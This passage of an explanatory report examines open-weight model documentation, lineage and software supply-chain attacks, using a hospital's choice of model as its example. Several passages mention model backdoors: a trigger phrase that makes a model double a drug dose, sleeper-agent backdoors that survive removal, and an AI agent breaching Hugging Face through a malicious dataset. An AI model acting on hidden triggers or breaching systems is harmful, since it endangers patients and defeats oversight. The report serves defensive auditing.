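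Nobody knows how many other models were built on undisclosed base models or have contaminated benchmark scores. Maverick, Qwen2.5, LAION-5B and Composer 2 are well-known cases because someone examined them and found a problem. Testers also tend to choose famous models, and the hospital's model is not famous. To estimate how often testing reveals something important that the documentation omits, researchers would have to choose models at random from a hosting platform, test them all the same way and compare the results with whatever documentation each one has.

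## What open-weight releases document, and how integrators use it

Several research teams have surveyed model documentation without testing the models themselves. They found that a few open-weight developers document almost everything an integrator might ask about, while the developers of the best-known open-weight models document much less. There is less evidence on whether good documentation helps integrators make better decisions.

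### Thirteen large developers

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using one flagship model from each. The indicators cover the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and its use after release. One indicator is whether the company names the models it built on, including any teacher model, and seven of the 13 did.

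Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. Wan and colleagues compiled reports for the other six from public sources, using an AI agent to help find information. Two members of the team independently scored every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then challenge their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

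Stanford CRFM's 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave 13 companies an average final score of 41 out of 100. The five that had published their flagship model's weights scored higher on average than the eight that hadn't. Among those five, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Writer, a company that kept its weights private, scored 72. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, concludes that openness goes along with transparency but doesn't guarantee it.

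The table gives the percentage of indicators that each open-weight developer met in five areas, from Wan and colleagues' results.

| Developer and model | Sources of data | Properties of data | Risks | Safeguards | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 71% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
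| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each scored 20% for data properties by disclosing only the size of their training data. The last column is relevant to the hospital's question about defects found later. Its seven indicators include whether a company explains how outsiders can report flaws and whether it discloses major security incidents. DeepSeek and Alibaba met none of them.

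Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM also released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so an integrator would have to check for contamination itself, as outsiders did with Qwen2.5.

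A company can score high even if its model is unsafe or its statements are false. For some indicators, it can earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party that has it. That may still help an integrator, who then knows whom to ask.

The average had been 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that transparency declined in 2025. But the 2025 Transparency Index kept only nine indicators unchanged from the 2024 edition, revised 36 and added 55. The companies changed too, and two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, tied for the lowest score. These changes make the size of the fall hard to interpret. Some specific changes are firmer evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Stanford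 had not published a 2026 edition of the Transparency Index by early December 2026.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. There are exceptions outside those sixteen, such as a Swiss national model, praised in the report's introduction, that was released with its weights, data and training code.

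### The 500 most-downloaded models

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376 had what they call safety-specific fields. While 425 stated a licence, only 106 had an acceptable-use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model.

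To measure how deeply the cards covered safety, Chae and colleagues counted words from twelve lists based on a US government guide to the risks of generative AI. This is a poor measure of quality. The word "capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, so a card containing the phrase "strong coding capabilities" would score in both categories. These were the two most common categories, found in 288 and 256 models. A card could also report that the model gave the wrong dose in 12 of 2,000 test summaries without using any word on the lists.

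Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in these word counts. The developer was a better predictor, since cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the words and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. Word counts are a crude measure and could have hidden a real relationship, and the sample covered popular models, so it can't show how they compare with obscure ones. Even so, an integrator has no reason to treat millions of downloads as a sign that somebody has documented the risks.

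Chae and colleagues also found that many safety sections rely on general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing any tests, the failures they revealed, or the kinds of attack that make the model less safe. Such warnings are of little use to a hospital, because they apply to every language model.

### Smaller developers

The hospital's model comes from a small company and probably wouldn't be among the 500. In *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues studied a much larger part of Hugging Face as of June 2024. Of 456,545 ready-to-use models, 15.9% had documentation of an evaluation and 2.2% had documentation of risks. The two teams used different methods, so the 2.2% isn't directly comparable with the 75% of popular models that had safety-specific fields. But a hospital that picks a little-known model will probably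 find no risk section.

Chakraborti and colleagues then analysed 7,902 openly licensed models with enough information for a closer comparison. After adjusting for factors such as the model's age, size and popularity, they found that developers who reported an evaluation were more likely to document risks too. But among 789 of these models that had entered Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by test scores, documentation for the higher-scoring models was less likely to cover risks and limitations.

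One explanation is that competition focuses developers on accuracy, and a high rank makes further testing seem unnecessary. The data can't confirm this because they record what developers wrote, not why they wrote it. Whatever the cause, an integrator who chooses the top-ranked model may get one with little documentation of its risks.

An empty section in a model's documentation can mean that the developer is withholding information, that nobody has taken the measurements, or that the developer thought the work was someone else's job. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 developers who had documented generative models on open platforms. Earlier research, mostly on conventional machine learning inside single organisations, had found that developers broadly knew what to write but lacked clear guidelines, incentives or support from managers. These 17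 faced more basic problems, questioning whether responsible-AI norms applied to open-source work and struggling to tell which properties of a model they could feasibly measure. Existing benchmarks often failed to capture what the models could do or what risks they posed.

They also had no clear rules about who should document what. In the hospital's case, the laboratory might regard medical risks as the small company's responsibility, while the company assumes the laboratory has already tested for them. The company couldn't safely copy the laboratory's card either, because fine-tuning can make a model less safe. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than the original models to produce toxic content. They also cite an analysis which found that developers often release fine-tuned models with less documentation than the originals.

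Seventeen interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they suggest that a longer form won't be enough to fill the gaps. If nobody has measured how often a model leaves out allergies, whoever fills in the form will leave a new field for that figure blank or enter a guess.

### Evidence outside the model card

Information missing from a model card may be available elsewhere. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) measured how much more an auditor finds by following a card's links. They studied 26 models that can write code, from ten publishers, and looked for evidence on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as consent, licensing, workers' pay and carbon emissions. Most of these don't concern safety, but an auditor could trace safety evidence the same way.

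Their collection came to 77 documents, including technical papers, dataset cards and code repositories. For each document and aspect, a language model answered five questions:

1. Does the document mention the aspect at all?
2. Does it do more than assert that the aspect exists or that someone considered it?
3. Does it specify a particular object, process or party?
4. Could an outsider identify that object, process or party?
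5. Does it provide something an outsider can check, such as a link, a figure or a named document?

The score is the number of yes answers before the first no, from 0 to 5. A model's score for an aspect is the highest that any of its documents achieved:

score(model, aspect) = max over its documents of score(document, aspect)

Two of the researchers scored a sample of 230 cases, and the language model gave exactly the same score as a human about 76% of the time.

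When Xu and colleagues scored the model cards alone, the average was 1.77 and 55% of the scores were zero. Adding the linked documents raised the average to 2.82 and cut the share of zeros to 34%. Some increase was almost inevitable, because the scoring rule kept the highest score and an extra document could never lower it. But the gains were large for some aspects that matter to an integrator, such as data quality and contamination checks, where the average rose from 0.50 to 2.46. None of the 26 cards used Hugging Face's field for carbon emissions, although several technical papers gave figures.

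Following the links in model cards didn't always help. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code averaged a low 1.10 with or without the linked material. Xu and colleagues found no evidence about working conditions for 85% of the models, even after reading everything the cards linked to.

Some links also led to evidence about the wrong model. The card for StarCoder2-15B links to a paper that gives emissions for the two smaller StarCoder2 models but defers the estimate for the 15-billion-parameter version to a later date. Two Qwen cards link to code repositories that Alibaba has since renamed and that now describe Qwen3. A tag on DeepSeek-Coder-V2 leads to a paper about an earlier DeepSeek model. Correcting several of these mismatches changed the averages by no more than 0.03. That offers little reassurance to an integrator using a single model, because a mismatch in that model's records might concern the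 test on which the integrator's decision depends.

Information about pretraining can be several links away. Six models in the study were fine-tuned to follow instructions and had cards that listed some of their training datasets, but five of these cards included only the data used after pretraining. Xu and colleagues traced these five models to their parent models and found pretraining data for four. The fifth model was listed on its card as its own parent. The hospital would have to search the same way, from the small company's card to the laboratory's card to the laboratory's technical report, and check at each step that the document describes the right version.

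### Hidden heritage

Links don't help if a developer never wrote the information down. Chae and colleagues use the term "hidden heritage" for influences from other models that a model card doesn't mention. A developer may train on text generated by another model, imitate that model's preferences, or use it to grade answers during training. Even with lineage tests, the integrator can't tell whether the way a model refuses requests, for instance, came from its developer or from another company's system.

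Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" to close this gap. The developer would name every base model and any other model that influenced the new one. For each, the developer would state how it influenced the new model, what it affected, and, if possible, what share of the training data came from it. In a section on alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends), the developer would state which training stages used human feedback, which used AI feedback, and how much of the AI feedback people had checked.

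The card also has a section on observed behaviour, where the developer would record how the model responded to a direct harmful request, a reworded one, a fictional framing, gradual escalation over several messages, and jailbreaks. The developer would also record the size and date of the test and whether people or a model judged the answers. Another section lists known failures and anything the developer did not test. Benchmark scores are optional because Chae and colleagues consider them less important than knowing where a model's behaviour came from.

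For the hospital, the heritage section would be the most valuable part, because it would name any teacher model. The medical section would help less, because its boxes suit a public chatbot. They cover whether the model avoids diagnosis without a disclaimer and avoids giving treatment instructions, but a discharge summary has to contain a diagnosis and treatment instructions. None of the boxes covers an allergy left out of the summary. A general template can't anticipate every use, so the hospital would still need its own tests.

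The card would also have to be kept current when the model is fine-tuned. It states that it applies to only one release, and that anyone who modifies the model must update or replace it. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that safety information tends to get separated from models as people adapt and republish them, and suggest that platforms could carry heritage information forward automatically.

### Whether documentation changes decisions

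Documentation is useful to an integrator only if it changes what the integrator does. For the 2021 paper *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Karen Boyd gave 23 engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud as they used it to solve a machine-learning problem. Eleven of them also received a datasheet describing the data. Those engineers opened and consulted it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others.

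Both groups had the data, so the engineers without a datasheet could in principle have found the same problems by inspection. They did notice some, but a written description helped people notice problems in data they already had. This supports the idea that documentation can be useful even to someone with full access to the thing it describes. However, the experiment was small and concerned datasets rather than model weights, and noticing a problem does not guarantee a better decision.

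Interviews suggest that engineers want this kind of information. Jiang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners about how engineers reuse models from Hugging Face. The practitioners valued a model's provenance, reproducibility and portability, and complained of missing information and of models that performed worse than their developers claimed. Having the weights didn't lead these practitioners to ignore the documentation, but they couldn't assume it was accurate.

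Liang and colleagues, who analysed 32,111 model cards in 2024, also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. They found a moderate association between the new cards and more weekly downloads. Better cards may therefore attract users, although a rise in downloads doesn't show that those users chose suitable models.

Paying customers may have more influence over what developers disclose than people who download models for free. In the Transparency Index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored on average more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, and so asks more about training data and tests. IBM advertises Granite on these grounds. But Amazon also sells its model mainly to businesses,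 and it scored only 39. This explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, since the group includes only four companies.

There is also evidence that disclosure often fails. Chae and colleagues cite research that found nutrition labels and privacy notices impose burdens and frequently leave people no better informed. They reply that model cards are for technically capable readers rather than ordinary consumers. That may be true of the engineers Boyd and Jiang studied, but it is less obviously true of a hospital committee deciding whether a 60-page technical report is reassuring. Chae and colleagues also say that controlled experiments on downstream developers are still needed, so we can't assume that a fuller card would lead the hospital to a safer choice.

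### Claims that an integrator can check

The main objection to relying on model cards is that developers write them about their own products. Developers can leave out unfavourable results, usually nobody audits what they include, and the text may go out of date when the model or a linked document changes. Chae and colleagues accept that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively. They also discuss "safetywashing", in which a company makes itself look safe by publishing measurements that have little to do with safety. A longer card could make this worse if readers take its length as a sign of care.

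One reply is that a specific claim gives others something to check. Suppose the small company's card states that doctors reviewed 2,000 summaries and found four dosing errors. The hospital reviews 500 of its own and finds eight. If the error rate were the same in both sets, each of the 12 errors would have a one-in-five chance of falling among the hospital's 500. The probability that eight or more of them would do so is

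Σ C(12, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(12−k), for k from 8 to 12, or about 0.0006

The hospital would have good reason to ask whether the company had tested easier cases, used a different version, or missed some errors. If the card had said only that the model "may make mistakes", the hospital would have had nothing to compare its results with, and eight errors in 500 would have seemed consistent with the warning.

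Xu and colleagues found different carbon emissions figures in the documentation for Code Llama, Meta's family of models for writing code. The card for one version gives 65.3 tonnes, while the technical paper, which Meta updated after releasing a larger version, gives 228.55 tonnes. Both documents list how many models their figure covers, nine in the card and twelve in the paper, so a reader can see that both figures may be right. With only the totals, the reader would see a contradiction but not know how to resolve it.

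The reply works best for claims about things the hospital can observe. The hospital can run a lineage test to check which base model the company used, and can repeat a benchmark if the company has published the prompts and settings, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

A statement that the company used no identifiable patient notes is just as specific, but the hospital couldn't confirm it from the weights. Someone would have to inspect the training data. The Transparency Index has an indicator for whether a third party has direct access to those data, and of the five open-weight developers that Wan and colleagues scored, only IBM met it.

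## What open-source supply-chain incidents show about missing records

If access can replace records, it should do so more easily for open-source software than for open-weight models, because a skilled reader can work out what each line of public source code does. Investigators have studied several of the worst open-source failures closely enough to establish what was public, which record was missing, and how somebody eventually noticed the problem.

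### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep a log of their activity. Volunteers maintain it, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In July 2013 the volunteers accepted a new feature from a contributor. Because of a flaw in the feature, anyone who could get a specially written message into a log could run their own code on the machine. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw, later known as Log4Shell, in November 2021, and it became public on 9 December.

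By then the faulty code had been open to inspection for more than eight years. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government's panel for investigating major cyber incidents, concluded in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that a focused review by someone with the right security experience could have found the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers had no resources for one. Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security tests would have missed the flaw, though an extensive audit of the code might have caught it.

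Once the flaw was public, organisations had to find out where they used Log4j, and most had no list. The developers couldn't supply one because they don't know who downloads their software. Log4j was also often buried inside other components, which made it hard to find with common scanning tools. One federal cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. Searching can only have taken up part of that time, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found that the organisations that responded best already understood where they used Log4j.

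A software bill of materials (SBOM) is meant to provide this information. The Board spoke with groups representing organisations that used SBOMs, and none reported having used one to find Log4j. It attributed this to inconsistent fields, missing version numbers and a lack of automation. Some governments have since moved to require SBOMs, but a list that a computer can't search for a particular version would not have saved the department much time.

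Somebody had to find the flaw by examining the code, and even a perfect list could only then have shown who was affected. The hospital might need both kinds of information if an outsider discovered a dangerous fault in the laboratory's base model. In one respect it would be better placed than a security team in 2021, because it has the weights and could use a lineage test to check whether its model descends from the faulty one. A customer who buys a product with a model hidden inside it can't run this test and would depend on the seller to name the model.

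### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins to his test machines were using an unusual amount of processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and announced in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor, which probably gave an attacker some way into the machine.

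An open-source project usually keeps its code in a public repository that records every change. For each new version, it also publishes a release file that others use to build and install the program. XZ's release files contained a line that activated the backdoor, but the repository did not, so someone could have checked all the repository's source code without seeing it. Most of the malicious code was in the repository too, but it was scrambled and stored in files that looked like test data. Freund pointed out that no test in version 5.6.0 used them.

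XZ had no verified link between the release file and the repository. Comparing the two would have revealed the extra line in the release, and so would an attestation that let users check whether an automated system had built the file from the repository alone. But Freund thought the person who added the malicious files was probably involved in the attack, and that person could also change the repository. They could have added the line there, at greater risk of someone noticing it. A truthful attestation would then have linked the release to source code that already contained the backdoor.

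Freund found the backdoor because its flaws slowed logins and caused errors in a tool that checks how programs use memory. Version 5.6.1 included changes meant to hide those errors. The backdoor also appeared to stay inactive under some debugging tools, so an inspector using one of them might have seen nothing wrong. Freund found it before most of the Linux distributions that had adopted the new versions had moved them beyond pre-release editions.

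A model's weights roughly correspond to XZ's release file, and its training data and code to the repository. Anyone who doubted the release file could have compared it with the repository. The hospital has the weights but not the small company's data or code, so it has nothing to compare them with. Publishing a file makes it easier to verify but doesn't mean anyone has verified it.

### Ultralytics

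Ultralytics is a widely used Python package for training and running models that recognise objects in images. In December 2024 attackers put four malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. The malware used victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first version was available for about 12 hours.

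Ultralytics used attestations, but only some of the malicious versions had them. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker first interfered with the project's automated build system, which then published two malicious versions on 4 and 5 December in the usual way, with valid attestations. On 7 December the attacker published two more using an old API token, a password-like credential that the project had failed to cancel. These had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository.

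The attestations did not lead to the discovery. Plushcap's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*, a summary of Snyk's account, attributes it to the abuse detection system of Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers. Users had also noticed unusual processor activity, and maintainers of other packages saw that the releases differed from the repository.

The attestations were more useful once the investigation had started. They showed that the releases of 4 and 5 December had come through the normal build process, so the malicious code had to be either in the repository or introduced during the build. Investigators therefore did not have to consider a stolen token for those releases, and they later found that the attacker had tampered with the build system's cached files. The releases of 7 December had no attestations, which helped investigators see that the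 attacker had changed methods.

A user could have treated the missing attestations as a warning, but PyPI noted that installation tools did not yet compare a release's provenance with what the project normally provided. How much such a check would help depends on how often honest releases lack attestations. Suppose that one release in 10,000 is malicious, and that half of malicious releases have no attestation, as happened with Ultralytics. Suppose also that 1% of honest releases have none, because a maintainer sometimes publishes by hand. The probability that a release without an attestation is malicious is then

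(0.0001 × 0.5) / (0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.005

or 0.5%, which is 50 times the starting probability. That would be a good reason to wait a few days before installing the release, though a poor reason to accuse anyone. For a release with a valid attestation, the probability would fall from 0.01% to about 0.005%. If a project never publishes attestations, their absence is no evidence at all.

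### A missing attestation in 2026

axios is a JavaScript library for sending requests over the web, with more than 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026 an attacker who had taken over the lead maintainer's account published two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, compared version 1.14.1 with the legitimate 1.14.0 and found that axios's own source code was identical. The only meaningful change was an extra dependency, a package that installs automatically along with axios. No axios code used it, and it gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

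The two versions had different publication records. Version 1.14.0 had reached npm, the main JavaScript registry, through trusted publishing, in which a project's automated build system submits the release and identifies itself with a short-lived credential. Version 1.14.1 had come directly from the maintainer's account, and the email address on the account had changed. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the malicious versions had no provenance and that npm does not reject a package that loses it. The warning signs were therefore available as soon as the attacker published the release, but npm still installed the package.

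The same sign would have been much less useful for version 0.30.4. The maintainer had set up trusted publishing only for the 1.x versions. The older 0.x versions still relied on a long-lived token, so nobody would have expected their releases to come through the build system.

According to the maintainer, quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), outsiders first detected the problem about 40 minutes after the first malicious release. They reported it on the project's page, but the attacker used the compromised account to delete the reports. Another contributor then warned users and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions less than three hours after the first appeared.

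Inspecting an affected computer afterwards could be misleading. The extra package deleted its malicious script and replaced its description file with a clean copy, so the installed files showed no trace of the instruction that had run the script. The registry held better evidence, but much of it also disappeared from public view when npm removed the release. Tafani-Dereeper had recorded the registry entries for both versions, so others can still compare them.

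OpenAI was among the companies affected. An automated workflow that it used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran version 1.14.1 of Axios. The workflow had access to the certificate that shows users an application comes from OpenAI. The company found no evidence of misuse and thought the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate, but still replaced it. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) gives the root cause as a mistake in the workflow's configuration. One step referred to a movable label instead of a fixed version of the code, and the workflow set no minimum age for new packages.

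An integrator can keep some of the necessary records itself. A lock file lists the exact version of each package a program uses, along with its hash, a short value computed from the package's contents that will almost certainly change if even one character does. The hospital could likewise record the hash of the weights file it tested and refuse to load any other. This would ensure that the model on the ward was the one the doctors had checked, though it would not show that the model was safe.

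A week before the axios attack, somebody put malware into LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use many different language models. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. It also explains that attestations let users notice when a release has not come through the usual process, but LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* describes the incident as a case in which the distributed package did not match the public source code. As with XZ, users could have noticed the mismatch only by comparing the two.

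### Valid attestations on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript tools. All 84 had valid attestations. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages from other publishers, including the AI company Mistral.

The attestations named the correct repository and build process because the attacker's code was running inside that process. A user who checked for the expected source would have found nothing wrong. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) corrects several reports that the packages met Level 3 of SLSA, a set of standards for how far users can trust a software build. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the software and signs a statement of where it came from. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't interfere with another or obtain the signing credentials. TanStack's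 build system did not meet that requirement, and the attacker exploited this weakness.

Other records did contain a warning, because both build runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, and a failed run should not normally publish anything. SLSA says that an alert for such cases could have revealed the attack within minutes, but the standard tools for verifying attestations don't check whether a run succeeded. Outside researchers noticed the packages in about 20 minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack thought discovery could have taken far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests.

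The TanStack attack affected OpenAI again. After the axios attack, OpenAI had begun to introduce provenance checks and a minimum age for new packages, but two employees' computers did not yet have the new settings and downloaded a malicious package (OpenAI, *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, 2026). The minimum age would have been more useful than the provenance checks, because the package's provenance was valid and others discovered the attack quickly. But a minimum age works only if somebody else examines the package during the wait. It can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises users to combine it with a way of finding and installing those fixes sooner.

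The hospital should read an attestation for a model with the same care. Suppose a signed statement from a well-isolated system showed that the small company's weights came from a particular dataset and training process. The hospital would then know that nobody had replaced the weights after training, but not whether a dosing table in the dataset was wrong, because the system would train on a faulty table just as reliably as on a correct one.

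### Code inside model files

A model download can contain ordinary malware as well as weights. Developers have distributed many models as pickle files, which use Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for reconstructing the saved data, and those instructions can start other programs. Loading a pickle file from a stranger can be as dangerous as running their software, even if the user never runs the model.

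In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files gave an attacker remote access to any computer that loaded them. The platform's scanner had not flagged the files, partly because the uploader had compressed them in an unusual way. After ReversingLabs reported the models, Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

Hugging Face's safetensors format makes this kind of attack much harder without relying on a scanner, because the file contains no instructions to run. It lists the size and position of each block of numbers in the model, then stores the numbers themselves. Some models still come with separate Python code for an unusual architecture, and an integrator has to review that code like any other software.

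Restricting what a weights file can do protects against malware better than documenting who made it. But the restriction doesn't affect what the model writes. A model trained to double a dose when a certain phrase appears in its prompt would still do so if loaded from a safetensors file.

In July 2026, an AI agent breached Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. An integrator that had recorded its model's hash before the breach could check for tampering by downloading the file again and comparing its hash with the recorded one.

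### How weights differ from code

Code is easier to investigate than weights once somebody suspects a problem. Freund could identify the line that activated the XZ backdoor, and Tafani-Dereeper could narrow the difference between two versions of axios to one added dependency. Two versions of a model may differ in billions of numbers, and a reader can't look up what any of them means. Khilar's method has found triggers from those differences only in small models, and no efficient test would detect the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues designed for certain networks.

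This strengthens the case for records about models, although readable code is less of an advantage in practice than it sounds. The Log4j flaw was in readable code for eight years before anyone reported it. Much of the XZ backdoor was in a public repository, but in a form that people couldn't read. Partly because of XZ, PyPI advises projects not to accept compiled programs, archives and other opaque files from contributors. An integrator can't apply that advice to an AI model, because the weights it needs to download are themselves an opaque file.

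Several of the software attacks also had side effects that people noticed without looking for an attack. The XZ backdoor slowed logins, the compromised Ultralytics package used too much processing power, and the TanStack malware broke tests. A backdoor in a model's weights would probably have no such effects. The model performs the same kind and amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not the trigger is present, so a discharge summary with a doubled dose would take no longer to write than a correct one.

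Popular packages have many users who might notice a problem. PyPI received 13 reports about the malicious LiteLLM releases, about one for every 9,000 downloads. That figure is only a rough guide because many of the downloads were probably automatic. Still, a specialised medical model with a few hundred users might go a long time without a report. These incidents are also only the ones somebody discovered.

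Outsiders can often check software by rebuilding it, but this is much harder with a model. SLSA recommends that independent parties build a package from the same source on their own machines. If the build is reproducible, any mismatch with the original is a sign of tampering. Rebuilding a model means repeating its training, which requires the training data and code. That is feasible for a small, fully open model such as Olmicro, but far too expensive for a leading model even if the developer published everything, and the copy might still differ slightly from the original. Most integrators will therefore never be able to check a training record this way, and need evidence from the time of training, such as an attestation or an inspection by a third party.

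Component lists also give clearer answers for software than for models. An organisation can check its SBOM to see whether it has axios 1.14.0 or the malicious 1.14.1. A flaw in a base model, however, may strengthen, weaken or disappear when another company fine-tunes the model. If the hospital learned that its model descended from a faulty one, it would know what to test for but would still have to run the test.

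The analogy is weakest for repairs. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, told users to go back to version 1.14.0 or 0.30.3 and to replace any passwords and keys that the malware might have stolen. Replacing the library was simple because the older version did the same job. Log4j was harder to repair. Its developers released a fix the day after the flaw became public, but researchers kept finding more flaws, which led to three more upgrades to version 2. The Cyber Safety Review Board described each decision to upgrade as a risk in itself, because a hurried change could disrupt the systems that depended on Log4j. Even so, a programmer could correct the faulty code directly, and other organisations could install the correction without redesigning their own software.

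A defect in a model may have no equivalent fix. The backdoors that Khilar and Hubinger and colleagues planted largely survived attempts to remove them. If the fault is in the base model, the laboratory may have to retrain it. The small company would then have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version, and the hospital would have to repeat its tests, because new weights could produce new errors.

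If the hospital were warned promptly about a defect, it could still stop using the model, go back to an earlier version without the fault, or ask doctors to check every summary for the affected drug. But if the fault came from the base model, earlier versions of the small company's model might have it too. Because a late repair could be so expensive, the hospital would gain most from training and evaluation records it could read before choosing the model.

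## What software bills of materials achieved, and their extension to models

An SBOM lists the packages a software product uses. The code of open-source packages is public, and someone with the product's source code and enough time could usually work out which packages it uses. But governments began asking for SBOMs in 2021 because that search takes too long once attackers know about a flaw. The results since then are the best evidence of what happens when customers demand documentation for public components.

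### What an SBOM contains

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, give an example from deepface, an open-source project for recognising faces. A tool called cdxgen examined the project and listed the packages it uses. In simplified form, one entry contains:

```
name:     facenet-pytorch
version:  2.5.3
license:  MIT
purl:     pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3
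```

The last line is a package URL, which combines the registry (PyPI), the name and the version in a form that a computer can look up. If somebody discovered a flaw in version 2.5.3, a company could search its SBOMs for that line and find every product that contains that version.

Most SBOMs use one of two formats, CycloneDX from the security non-profit OWASP or SPDX from the Linux Foundation. In 2021 NTIA published a list of minimum elements for any SBOM. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) explains that the SBOM must give, for each component, the supplier, name, version, another unique identifier and its relationships to other components. The SBOM must also record who compiled it and when.

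### From a federal order to a choice for each agency

President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 made SBOMs part of US policy on buying software. Memorandum M-22-18 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) later required federal agencies to obtain a "self-attestation" before using certain software from outside producers. This was a form on which the producer stated that it followed secure development practices. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM but didn't have to, although Bhuiyan and colleagues describe the executive order as a mandate for SBOMs.

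Unlike the attestations that Ultralytics and TanStack published, the attestation form described a company's general practices rather than the origin of a particular file, so a customer could not check a download against it.

OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, told agency heads that they are each ultimately responsible for the software on their networks. The law firm Wiley's note *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) confirms that the new memorandum cancelled both M-22-18 and its companion, M-23-16.

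OMB's reasons are relevant to proposals for more documentation of AI models. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* quotes OMB's complaint that the form imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and favoured compliance over real investment in security. OMB also thought that the form's uniformity had kept agencies from working out what assurance they needed.

Agencies may still ask for self-attestations and SBOMs, according to SecurityWeek. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) notes that the memorandum directs agencies to CISA's draft SBOM guidance, among other resources. Mayer Brown describes the rescission as a shift from uniform rules to a separate approach for each agency, with uncertain effects on security.

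CISA and agencies from other countries published the final version of that guidance, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), on 29 July. It replaces NTIA's 2021 list and covers all software, including open-source and AI software, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026). The US government leaves each agency to decide whether to ask for an SBOM.

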